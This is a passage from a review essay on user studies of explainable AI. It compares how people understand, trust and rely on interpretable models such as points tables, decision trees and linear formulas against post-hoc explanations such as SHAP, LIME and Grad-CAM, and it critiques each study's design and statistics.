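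The test of the points table wasn't fair either. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the sexist model gives men 39 points and women 37, a difference that is easy to overlook. The applicant's points in that table add up to 243, well above the 210 needed for approval, but the total printed beneath it is 201. That is the sum from the other model's table, which doesn't include gender. Anyone who checked the arithmetic would have found that the table didn't explain the refusal.

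John-Mathews is more convincing on how companies choose explanations. Among people who faced the sexist refusal, 55% criticised it when they got no explanation and 38% when they got counterfactuals (p = 0.016). A bank that tested all the options and chose the one with the fewest complaints would end up hiding the discrimination. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar danger in choosing a chart by how much people trusted it.

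### Trees, formulas and random forests

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people who might use such models at work. They recruited 168 people in the United States who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school workers used models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year. The real estate workers used models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

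Each person used one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP charts. For each model, people predicted the output for one student or house, named the feature that mattered most to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

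Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes in either task. For predicting the output, the p-value was 0.30 in both domains. But these comparisons average the tree with the formula, and people did very differently with the two. The paper's counts of answers give these success rates for naming the most important feature:

| Model | Students | Houses |
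|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | 39% at most |
| Linear formula | 94% | 85% |
| Random forest without SHAP | 87% | 63% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 96% | 85% |

The formula did about as well as the forest with SHAP, and the tree did worse than both. In the housing task, at most 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the same answer, so at most 39% can have been right. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, whether or not it was the most important.

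The tree did much better when people had to predict an output. In the housing task, their predictions were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the formula (p = 0.002) or the forest without SHAP (p < 0.001). This makes sense because anyone can follow a house down the branches to an output, while the diagram doesn't show how important a feature is across the whole model. Among people who worked in schools, the differences in prediction accuracy weren't significant.

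The null result for the most important house feature is also doubtful. Out of 160 times, people answered correctly 120 times for the forests and at most 101 times for the interpretable models. A gap of that size would normally be significant, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.108, so the test or the counts may be wrong.

People rated interpretable models as more confusing in both domains (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001), and in the housing task they also felt they understood them less (p = 0.014). Bell and colleagues nevertheless summarise their four measures as showing no difference. They suggest that visible model internals can overload people with information.

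Even the baseline group, which saw the forest without SHAP, had an explanation, because every participant saw how important each feature was to the model overall. That information was enough to answer the second task, so a tree diagram could add little except a distraction. In the French experiment, the baseline group knew nothing about how the algorithm weighed its inputs, so a readable model could add far more.

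Each person also made only one prediction per model, and some misread the second task as a question about the particular student or house they were shown. A design like this can miss quite large differences, so the results are better evidence that interpretable models have no automatic advantage than that they have no advantage at all.

### Interpretable models for images

A points table works because its inputs mean something to the reader. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, so designers have to make its steps readable in some other way. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared three attempts at this with one post-hoc method:

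- Grad-CAM, the post-hoc method, draws a heat map of the regions that mattered to an ordinary neural network.
- BagNet scores small patches of the image separately and adds the scores up. Its heat map shows the numbers it adds.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with patches it has stored from training photographs.
- ProtoTree arranges comparisons of that kind in a decision tree.

The researchers ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 people in each. In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Most of the images showed birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations. They also tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet, which has photographs of many kinds of things.

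| Method | Images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, and interpretable models had no consistent advantage. With birds, people accepted BagNet's wrong predictions 18 percentage points less often than its correct ones, while the gap was 5 points for the network explained with Grad-CAM. With ImageNet, the gap was 2 points for BagNet and 16 for the Grad-CAM network.

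Kim and colleagues blame confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes people inclined to believe the prediction that comes with it. That may be right, but the researchers did not include a group that judged predictions without explanations, because its members would have had no basis for their answers. Those answers would have shown how often people say "correct" by default. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the belief the explanations caused.

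In the second task, people saw four possible species for the same bird, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the right one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model's choice was right, people picked the right species 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. When the model's choice was wrong, they picked the right species 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet, so neither helped people much in correcting the model's mistakes.

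BagNet always predicts the species with the strongest heat map, so people who could read the maps would know its output every time. But when the researchers asked which species the model had chosen, people were right only 50% of the time when its prediction was correct and 30% when it was wrong. With Grad-CAM, they were right 69% and 54% of the time. BagNet's maps for the four leading species look much alike to people, so the maps were of little use even though they show the model's actual calculation.

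ProtoPNet and ProtoTree had a different problem. ProtoTree matches a patch of the new photograph with a stored patch and gives the match a similarity score, but people's own ratings of similarity had almost no correlation with these scores (0.06). People understood decision trees in general, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly. They could follow the order of the steps but could not check the judgment made at each one, whereas anyone can check in the points table that a loan of €1,500 gets 43 points.

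Participants saw only part of each model, because ProtoPNet has 2,000 stored patches and ProtoTree has 511 decision points. The researchers showed them only the matches behind a ProtoPNet prediction, or asked them to make the last two decisions in ProtoTree, because early trials had shown that anything more was overwhelming. It's questionable whether these models are simple enough to count as interpretable when compared with a short points table.

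Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, avoided some of these problems by explaining the same neural network in three ways. They drew artificial animals, biased the data so that the network would use features such as colour as well as the position of the legs, and asked 240 people which features were relevant. Each person saw one of three displays of about equal size:

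- A grid of animals sorted by the network's output, with no explanation.
- Counterfactual images, which show an animal changing until the network changes its answer. The network was of a special type that can run backwards, so these images matched its calculations exactly.
- "Concepts", groups of highlighted image regions found by a separate post-hoc procedure.

People did better with the grid of examples than with the concepts, and about as well as with the counterfactuals, though the counterfactuals helped them identify some features more accurately. The concepts may have failed because they correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). But the counterfactuals were exact and still helped only about as much as the grid, so faithfulness alone can't make an image explanation useful. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues also found that people judged a model fit for use even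 when they knew it was biased, which is another reason to measure trust and understanding separately.

### Explanations from inside a recommender

Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, compared explanations from inside and outside a model that recommends food. They gave 80 people, mostly students, three recipes from three different recommenders. Each recipe came with three written explanations, and participants rated how effective and convincing these were.

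A scoring formula selected the first two recipes, and separate models generated the explanations. A random forest trained on which recipes earlier users had accepted helped select the third, and the forest's own most important feature was used as the explanation. People rated the explanations of the third recipe lower than those of the first (p = 0.04). The difference between the second and third was not significant (p = 0.13).

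This is weak evidence against explanations from inside the model. The recommender and usually the recipe changed along with the explanations, and everyone saw the three recommenders in the same order, so people may have been tired when they reached the last one. One kind of explanation must also have pulled down the last recommender's average. It compared the recommended recipe with a similar one that the system had rejected, and people rated it far below the other two explanations of the third recipe (p < 0.0001).

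The third recipe allows a cleaner comparison, because two of its explanations used different methods for the same recipe and recommender. One came from the forest. The other came from a separate decision tree, using a method Buzcu and colleagues borrowed from the first recommender. Their ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.70).

A random forest isn't an inherently interpretable model. Its list of important features is the same for every recipe, so the list may be accurate without explaining to a user why the system picked a particular one. The study also collected only ratings, so it can't show which explanations people understood.

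### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can test what an interpretable model itself contributes by keeping the model the same and varying what people see of it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, did this with 200 people and two interpretable models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Each participant saw four explanations of one model: its structure, a plot of its decision boundary, a counterfactual and a list of feature importances. For each explanation, they judged one statement about information it showed and one about information it left out.

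People understood the feature importances and the picture of the boundary significantly better than the counterfactual or the model's structure, even though the model was simple enough to read. This fits the ratings of confusion in the American experiment. People were also more likely to read too much into the importances and the picture, and those who did tended to be overconfident. This suggests that an easier explanation can cause mistakes of its own, which clarity ratings would not reveal.

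*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) kept the form of the explanations the same and varied the method. Every explanation was a list of features with their contributions. Some came directly from an interpretable model built on polynomials, and others from LIME or SHAP applied to a neural network. Participants studied explanations of eight bird pictures, four for each of two species. They then saw only the explanations of five new pictures and guessed which species the model had chosen.

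People guessed significantly better with the polynomial model. This is probably the best evidence that an interpretable model can help even when its explanation looks like a post-hoc one. One straightforward reason is that contributions taken directly from a model add up to its real score, whereas a LIME explanation only approximates it. But the polynomial model's lists could also include pairs of features, such as a beak shape together with a wing colour, so the extra information may have helped people. The researchers who designed the polynomial model also ran the comparison.

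The approximation errors can be large. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a test of how well SHAP and LIME recovered the known feature importances of an interpretable model. The test measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. A general-purpose version of SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME never exceeded about 0.63, however many samples it used. Only about six of LIME's top ten features belonged in the top ten, and a user could not tell from a LIME chart which six they were.

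Researchers can also keep the form and method of explanation the same and change the model. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) describes a way of training a black box so that simple post-hoc explanations fit it better. In a user study, people needed significantly fewer steps to complete a task when they had post-hoc explanations of a model trained this way than when they had explanations of an ordinary model, and they found the former more useful. A black box may therefore offer some of the benefits people expect from interpretable models if its designers make it easier to approximate.

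### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from how much of the model each group saw. In the French experiment, only the interpretable model came with a complete rule, and participants who saw it did best on the questions that required one. In the American experiment, everyone had an overview of the model, and the interpretable model had no overall advantage. The interpretable image classifiers were too large to show in full, and people did no better with them than with Grad-CAM.

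*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which had no human participants, suggests that post-hoc explanations convey little information mostly because users see only one of them. It measures how much explanations convey by building a new predictor out of them. On AUC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original black box scored 0.917, an interpretable model 0.900 and the predictor built from SHAP explanations 0.895. SHAP explanations therefore conveyed nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model did.

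But a computer assembled that predictor, and people may not be able to do the same. In the Dutch housing experiment by Röber and colleagues, people who saw 40 explanations in a row still couldn't predict the model's output for new houses significantly better than people who had seen none. A refused applicant normally gets only one explanation. A short rule that people can consult may therefore be much more useful to them than the same information spread over hundreds of charts.

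The type of data matters because it determines whether people can check a model's steps. A points table uses loan amounts and years in work in the same sense that an applicant understands them, but a model's similarity score for two patches of feathers doesn't match what a person means by similar. A model can therefore be interpretable in design without being interpretable to its users. The results for tables and images are compatible if the requirement is that readers can verify each step themselves.

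User ratings alone can also overstate or understate how much an explanation or an interpretable model helps people. SHAP made French participants more confident that they could change the outcome, but it didn't improve their answers. American real-estate workers predicted verdicts on houses better with the decision tree than with the unexplained forest, but they didn't feel that they understood the tree any better.

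Interpretable models also differ too much to be judged as a single group. The tree and the formula gave opposite results on the two American tasks. In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024), people compared three interpretable models that predicted whether students would succeed, each explained with a short text and a graph. They rated the researchers' own model significantly higher than the other two for usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability and conciseness. The outcome of a comparison with SHAP may therefore depend on which interpretable model the researchers choose.

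An experiment with three groups could settle much of this. The first would see a complete points table, the second SHAP bars for the same points system, and the third SHAP bars for an equally accurate black box. All three would answer the same questions and get credit for saying "I don't know" when the explanation didn't contain the answer. Any difference between the first two groups would come from what people saw, since the model would be the same, and any difference between the last two would come from the model, since the form and method of explanation would be the same. The French experiment included the first and third groups but not the second.

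## Experiments that show people an interpretable model in full

When people misread a SHAP chart, part of the reason may be that SHAP's numbers can leave out how the model works. An interpretable model shown in full is an exact explanation, so if people still can't predict the model's output or spot its mistakes, the cause must be the display, the task or the readers themselves. John-Mathews's complete points table helped people on every measure, but experiments with other complete models have had more mixed results.

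### An apartment-price formula, visible or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They preregistered all four, meaning that they put their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression. The shorter version of this model used two facts about each apartment:

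$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore comes to $1,015,000. The longer version kept these numbers and added six more facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Four groups each got one version, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and a fifth group got no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded price. Differences between the four groups with a model therefore came from how the model looked.

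Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The model was much easier to predict for people who saw the short formula than for the other three groups (p < 0.001). In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen this formula made first guesses close to the model's predictions before seeing them, apparently because they had learned the rule.

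The long visible formula was the hardest to predict. The published test statistics imply that people who saw its eight coefficients did worse than people who used the same model with the coefficients hidden (p ≈ 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.007 in the second). Few people will work out eight products in their heads, even though a formula with eight terms is interpretable by most definitions. One coefficient may also have looked like an error, because the formula subtracted money for each additional room.

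### Whether people followed the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the short visible formula more closely than the long hidden one, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.50). In the first experiment, people shown the short visible formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to those predictions. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

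Most people would have made better estimates if they had followed the model more. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

For the third experiment, the researchers asked people to estimate all the prices before they heard about any model, and then to revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed them to calculate a standard measure called weight of advice:

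$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight people gave the advice again did not differ significantly between the short visible formula and the long hidden one (p = 0.21). Whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert also made no significant difference (p = 0.70).

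These planned comparisons change the formula's length and visibility together, so they could miss an effect of visibility alone. The paper's appendix has the statistics needed to separate these effects. Seeing the formula led people to stray slightly further from the model's prices in the first experiment (p = 0.016) but to give its advice more weight in the third (p = 0.001). Showing people how a model works evidently has no dependable effect on how much they rely on it.

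### Catching a large mistake

The twelfth apartment was invented to test whether participants would notice a bad prediction. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both versions of the model add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so both priced it at about $1.5 million. A participant who noticed the strange layout should have estimated a much lower price. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than those who couldn't.

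The eleventh apartment was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000, but the short formula put its price at $1,190,000. People without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with one. The effect of showing the formula is less clear. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula gave estimates further from the true price (p < 0.001) but not significantly closer to the model's (p = 0.24). These results are hard to reconcile, because if an estimate between the two prices moves away from one, it moves the same distance towards the other. The evidence from the invented apartment is more consistent, although that apartment has no true price to check against.

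Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is information overload, in which the numbers in the formula distract people from the apartment. The second is anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen or written down. People who could predict the model well had just written down a very high price, while those with a hidden formula had written down a lower one, seemingly because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

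The later experiments tested these ideas. The table shows whether seeing the model's formula changed people's estimates for the invented apartment. Wherever the p-value is low, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

| Experiment | People compared | Change to the procedure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | None | 0.003 |
| 2 | 598 | All prices divided by ten | below 0.001 |
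| 3 | 802 | Own estimate before seeing the model | 0.85 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guess at the model's output | below 0.001 |
| 4, warning | 403 | The same, with a warning about the layout | 0.996 |

The second experiment ruled out that New York's prices had confused participants. The third experiment's result is consistent with both explanations, because participants had already studied each apartment and had their own first estimate as an anchor. In the fourth, participants didn't have to guess the model's output, so that guess could not act as an anchor, yet the harm from showing the formula came back. Anchoring on the guess therefore can't be the whole cause. The harm disappeared when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

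The message's effect was less clear for another invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. With the message, the gap between visible and hidden formulas was no longer significant (p = 0.10), but the published figures suggest that the reduction in the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2).

Information overload is a plausible explanation, but a weaker one than the paper suggests. The fourth experiment used only the short formula, which gave people just three numbers to take in. If too many numbers were the problem, the mistake should also have been harder to notice with eight coefficients than with two, but the harm from showing the formula did not differ significantly between the long and short versions (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13 in the first two experiments).

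The formula may instead have given people a reason to accept the price. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 can see exactly where the $1.5 million came from, and may mistake an explanation of the calculation for a justification. The red message would have helped these people too, because it also asked them to consider the layout. Asking participants afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had would help to distinguish persuasion from overload, because overloaded participants wouldn't know the answer.

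### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can misunderstand an exact explanation by failing to use what is on the screen or by finding things in it that aren't there. Xuan and colleagues measured both with their logistic regression and decision tree, which predicted whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). Because the models were simple, the researchers could ensure that all four kinds of explanation were faithful.

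Participants judged whether each statement was true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation, so guessing would be right a third of the time. "Cannot infer" was always the right answer for statements about information that the explanation left out.

| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
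| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model's structure | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures are conversions of the paper's regression results.)

In the bottom row, people saw the whole model. A typical statement about the decision tree was that raising a person's blood pressure to 130 would change their result from low risk to high. People could check this by following the branches, yet only half of the answers about the models' structure were right.

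The decision surface was a coloured plot of how one person's prediction would change if two measurements changed and the other five stayed the same. One plot for the decision tree showed glucose and BMI, and participants had to judge the statement that these were the two most influential of the seven measurements in that person's result. They couldn't tell this from the plot, because it showed nothing about the effect of the other five. Xuan and colleagues had picked the two measurements at random from those the model used. But about three quarters of participants gave a definite answer to statements of this kind instead of saying they couldn't tell.

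The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. A simpler reason is that people expect an explanation to mention whatever matters most. That assumption is sensible when the explanation comes from a doctor, who is unlikely to pick two measurements at random. It fails here only because a program drew the plot.

Feature importance misled people in another way. Its bars showed how heavily the model relied on each measurement overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. Participants still judged whether a higher BMI and a greater age would raise the predicted risk. Most people already have an opinion about that, as Collaris and colleagues' participants did about crime and house prices, and can easily mistake it for something the chart showed.

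### Why the easy explanations misled people

People rated the decision surface as the easiest explanation to understand, followed by feature importance, the counterfactual and the model's structure. The decision surface and feature importance also had the lowest scores on missing information. People who understand everything an explanation shows have little reason to suspect that it leaves anything out. Those who read too much into an explanation were significantly overconfident only with feature importance and the model's structure.

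Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of only 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. Some of the counterfactuals' better score might therefore come from participants who chose that option because they were confused rather than because they understood. The evidence for this is slight, because the least confident participants chose it hardly more often than average.

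The link between ease and error is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. People did significantly worse on missing information with the two easy explanations than with counterfactuals, but not significantly worse than with the model's structure, which they found hardest. The statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been trickier than others.

In perhaps the oddest result, participants rated the decision surface 0.63 points higher than the model's structure on a seven-point scale for being "sufficiently detailed", even though the structure leaves nothing out and the decision surface covers only two of the seven measurements for one person. They were presumably rating how much they had learned from each explanation.

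### Tables, trees and rules

The same simple model can often be written in several forms. The four-row disease table could be a tree that tests A and then B, or four rules such as "IF A and not B THEN 15%". In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rule. Ordinary rules test one input at a time, while oblique rules test a weighted combination of inputs, such as whether twice the income plus three times the years in work exceeds a threshold.

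Participants solved problems using these formats. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and afterwards they clearly preferred tables for ease of use. Xuan and colleagues' participants also did best with the display they found easiest when answering questions about what an explanation contained. The tasks probably favoured tables, because when a table has a row for every combination of conditions, users can classify a case by finding the right row. This advantage should shrink as more inputs add more rows.

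### When people prefer longer rules

Designers of interpretable models usually try to keep them short, and Huysmans and colleagues supported this practice by finding that people were slower and less accurate with larger models. But users also have to believe a model's rules, and *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) argues that people don't necessarily find shorter rules more believable. The paper calls one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Anybody could apply one of its example rules, which predicts a high quality of life in cities where musicians have made records and at least 22 companies or organisations are based, but few people find it convincing.

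In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a model that listed a weight for every attribute. Allahyari and Lavesson had 100 students compare models of different sizes. The students found larger models more understandable when the subject was labour, which they were expected to know about, and smaller models more understandable when it was contact lenses.

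Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own experiments on a crowdsourcing site. Participants saw a short rule and a long one that applied to similar numbers of cases, and said which was more plausible. In the mushroom data, for example, the rule that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous covers 2,160 mushrooms without an error. Another rule names five features, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a silky stalk, and covers 2,192 without an error.

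The table gives the correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it, measured with Kendall's tau. A positive number means people preferred longer rules. The last column covers a separate group who had to pass a quiz on the meaning of "and".

| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Correlation | Correlation after the quiz on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
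| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People never showed a significant preference for shorter rules, and they preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. The quiz tested whether people understood "and", which they can misread in a rule. In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" describes two groups of guests, whereas in a rule every condition must hold. Among people who passed the quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

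Misreading may therefore explain some of the preference. But adding these questions to the quiz also raised the failure rate from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the people who remained were probably more careful in other ways too. The mushroom result also depends on only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people. It is decent evidence that people don't generally prefer short rules, but much weaker evidence that they generally prefer long ones.

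Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration of the fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Preferring a longer rule need not be the same mistake, because extra conditions limit the cases a rule applies to, and a narrower rule can be right more often. The participants had no figures on how accurate either rule was, so they could reasonably think five signs of poison were better evidence than one.

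When the researchers did supply figures, a new group saw each film rule's confidence (the share of matching films it gets right) and its support (which depends on how many films it covers). People preferred rules with higher confidence (a correlation of 0.24), but support made no detectable difference. In one pair, one rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the other for 53% of 55 films. The one-point advantage means almost nothing with only 55 films, but a reader who looks only at confidence would choose the second rule.

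### Readable models and readable displays

Interpretability is a property of the model, but a display of that model is intelligible only if people can use it to do what they need to do. In all of these experiments, an interpretable model was not always intelligible when displayed. Seeing the short formula helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Xuan and colleagues' participants answered 85% of questions correctly when shown a picture of part of a model, and 50% when shown the whole model.

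A readable model may therefore still be useful even if people do poorly with one display of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading test case by reading the coefficients, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. An analyst with time to look for weaknesses may benefit from the same formula that hindered participants who were paid $2.50 to price a dozen apartments.

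The researchers suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. Experimental evidence directly supports the warning. The third experiment offers some support for asking for an estimate first, but it had no comparison group that skipped this step. None of the experiments tested hiding the formula until people asked for it.

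Xuan and colleagues propose showing explanations in pairs, such as a decision surface next to a chart of feature importance, so that each provides information the other lacks. They suggest this because nobody could list everything that a single explanation leaves out. They leave testing to future work, which would need to show whether people still notice an unusual case when a second display gives them more to look at.

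## Rating surveys, interviews and eye tracking

Some researchers have surveyed people to find out which AI explanations they like best, asking each person to rate several. Others have interviewed people, watched them work or tracked their eyes to learn how they form these opinions.

### Rating five kinds of model

*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021) found a much less gradual trade-off between explainability and performance than textbooks and reviews often show. It compared users' opinions on four datasets with the usual ranking, in which explainability falls steadily as performance rises. That ranking runs from linear regression to decision trees, support vector machines (which draw a boundary between two classes), ensembles such as random forests, and finally deep neural networks.

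The same team then ran a larger study, *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022), with medical students recruited through Prolific. Over 40% of them had no experience with AI. One group of 100 saw models that predict heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and another group of 101 saw models that look for tumours in brain scans. Everyone rated the explanations of all five kinds of model on a seven-point scale. The explanations were pictures based on each model's own workings, but a neural network has no readable workings to draw.

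| Model, in textbook order | Accuracy, heart | Median rating, heart | Accuracy, brain | Median rating, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

People rated trees and forests highest, regression and support vector machines lower, and neural networks lowest. This doesn't match the textbook ranking, under which both columns of ratings would fall from top to bottom. Linear regression, a supposedly explainable model, was the least accurate on both datasets, and people liked its explanations less than those of the tree or the forest.

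The ratings seem to depend more on the pictures than on the models. The forest contained 100 trees, too many to take in at once, but participants didn't see them all, which Herm and colleagues think may be why they rated it about as highly as a single tree. They also suggest that linear regression and support vector machines were rated about equally because the same kind of picture suits both. They conclude that the design of an explanation largely determines how good people think it is. This is plausible, because changing the model made little difference when the picture stayed similar. But the trees and the other pictures also contained different information, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap in their ratings came from form.

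The brain-scan ratings also show how little such opinions depend on the model's quality. About 55% of the scans had no tumour, so a program that always answered "no tumour" would have been more accurate than the linear regression and within three percentage points of the tree. Participants didn't know how accurate the models were, and they gave the tree's explanation a middling score.

### Adding explanations to the neural network

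In a second survey, Herm and colleagues asked 98 medical students to rate the brain-scan network with no explanation and with five kinds of post-hoc explanation.

| Explanation | Median rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Areas that matter to the model in general | 3 |
| Changes to the scan that would alter the prediction | 4 |
| Areas that did not matter to this prediction | 5 |
| Areas that mattered to this prediction | 6 |
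| Similar scans and their predictions | 6 |

Every explanation did significantly better than no explanation. Herm and colleagues infer that people prefer easily understood explanations of single predictions. Another reason may be that a medical student can check a highlighted tumour by eye. The researchers remark that the highlighting supported participants' own view of the tumour's size and location. If the network had relied on a label in the corner of the scan, a faithful explanation would have highlighted the label, and students would probably have rated the explanation lower.

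The unexplained network scored 2 in both surveys, so comparing their results seems reasonable. By that comparison, people rated a neural network with a good post-hoc explanation (6) higher than a decision tree explained by its own structure (4). This would be a point against interpretable models if high ratings meant people understood the network. Herm and colleagues assume that ratings, understanding and performance go together, but they measured only ratings.

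### Curves, bars and examples

A partial dependence plot is a curve showing how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. In the two-input disease model, if half of all people have B, the plot for A rises from 12.5% without A to 37.5% with it. For *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods* (2022), Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues surveyed 60 students about partial dependence plots and three other explanations: a LIME chart, a SHAP chart for one decision and a SHAP chart for the whole model. About 36 of the students were AI novices and 24 were experts.

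The students read about a graduate school applicant with high test scores and poor grades, whose application an AI system had assessed. They then rated how understandable, useful, trustworthy, informative and satisfying each explanation was. Partial dependence plots got the highest ratings, followed by LIME and then the two SHAP charts. For trust, partial dependence plots and LIME scored above the neutral midpoint, and both SHAP charts scored below it.

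Aechtner and colleagues found that novices liked partial dependence plots, which are global explanations, even more than experts did. The researchers had expected novices to prefer local explanations, which are less overwhelming. Experts liked the global SHAP chart but novices didn't, and their ratings of it differed significantly on informativeness and satisfaction. Novices therefore seem to have disliked that particular chart rather than global explanations in general.

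To find out whether explanations increase trust, the researchers also asked the students whether each one had increased theirs. People may not know what changed their minds, so a comparison with students who saw no explanation would be better evidence. The students also seem to have seen the methods in a fixed order, and their five ratings of each method became more alike as the questionnaire went on. This may have been because many students were giving each method a single overall rating by the end.

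Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) tested more kinds of data. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare explanations of neural networks for images, text, audio and sensor readings. People preferred explanations by example for every kind of data except text, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words. This is probably because highlighted words are easy to read, whereas a highlighted stretch of a sound wave means little to most people. Examples also ranked joint first for the brain scans. But people can like an example because it helps them judge the case themselves, as photographs did in Yang and colleagues' leaf experiment, even if it doesn't teach them how the model works.

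None of these rankings can show whether form or method led to the higher rating, because people rated each explanation as a whole. A partial dependence plot and a SHAP bar chart look different, are calculated differently and give different information. Only the partial dependence plot shows how better grades would change the average prediction. Aechtner and colleagues also wrote a guide to each chart, and some guides may have been clearer than others. Any of these differences could explain why SHAP came last, and a redesigned SHAP chart might have done much better.

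### Redesigning four explanations with users

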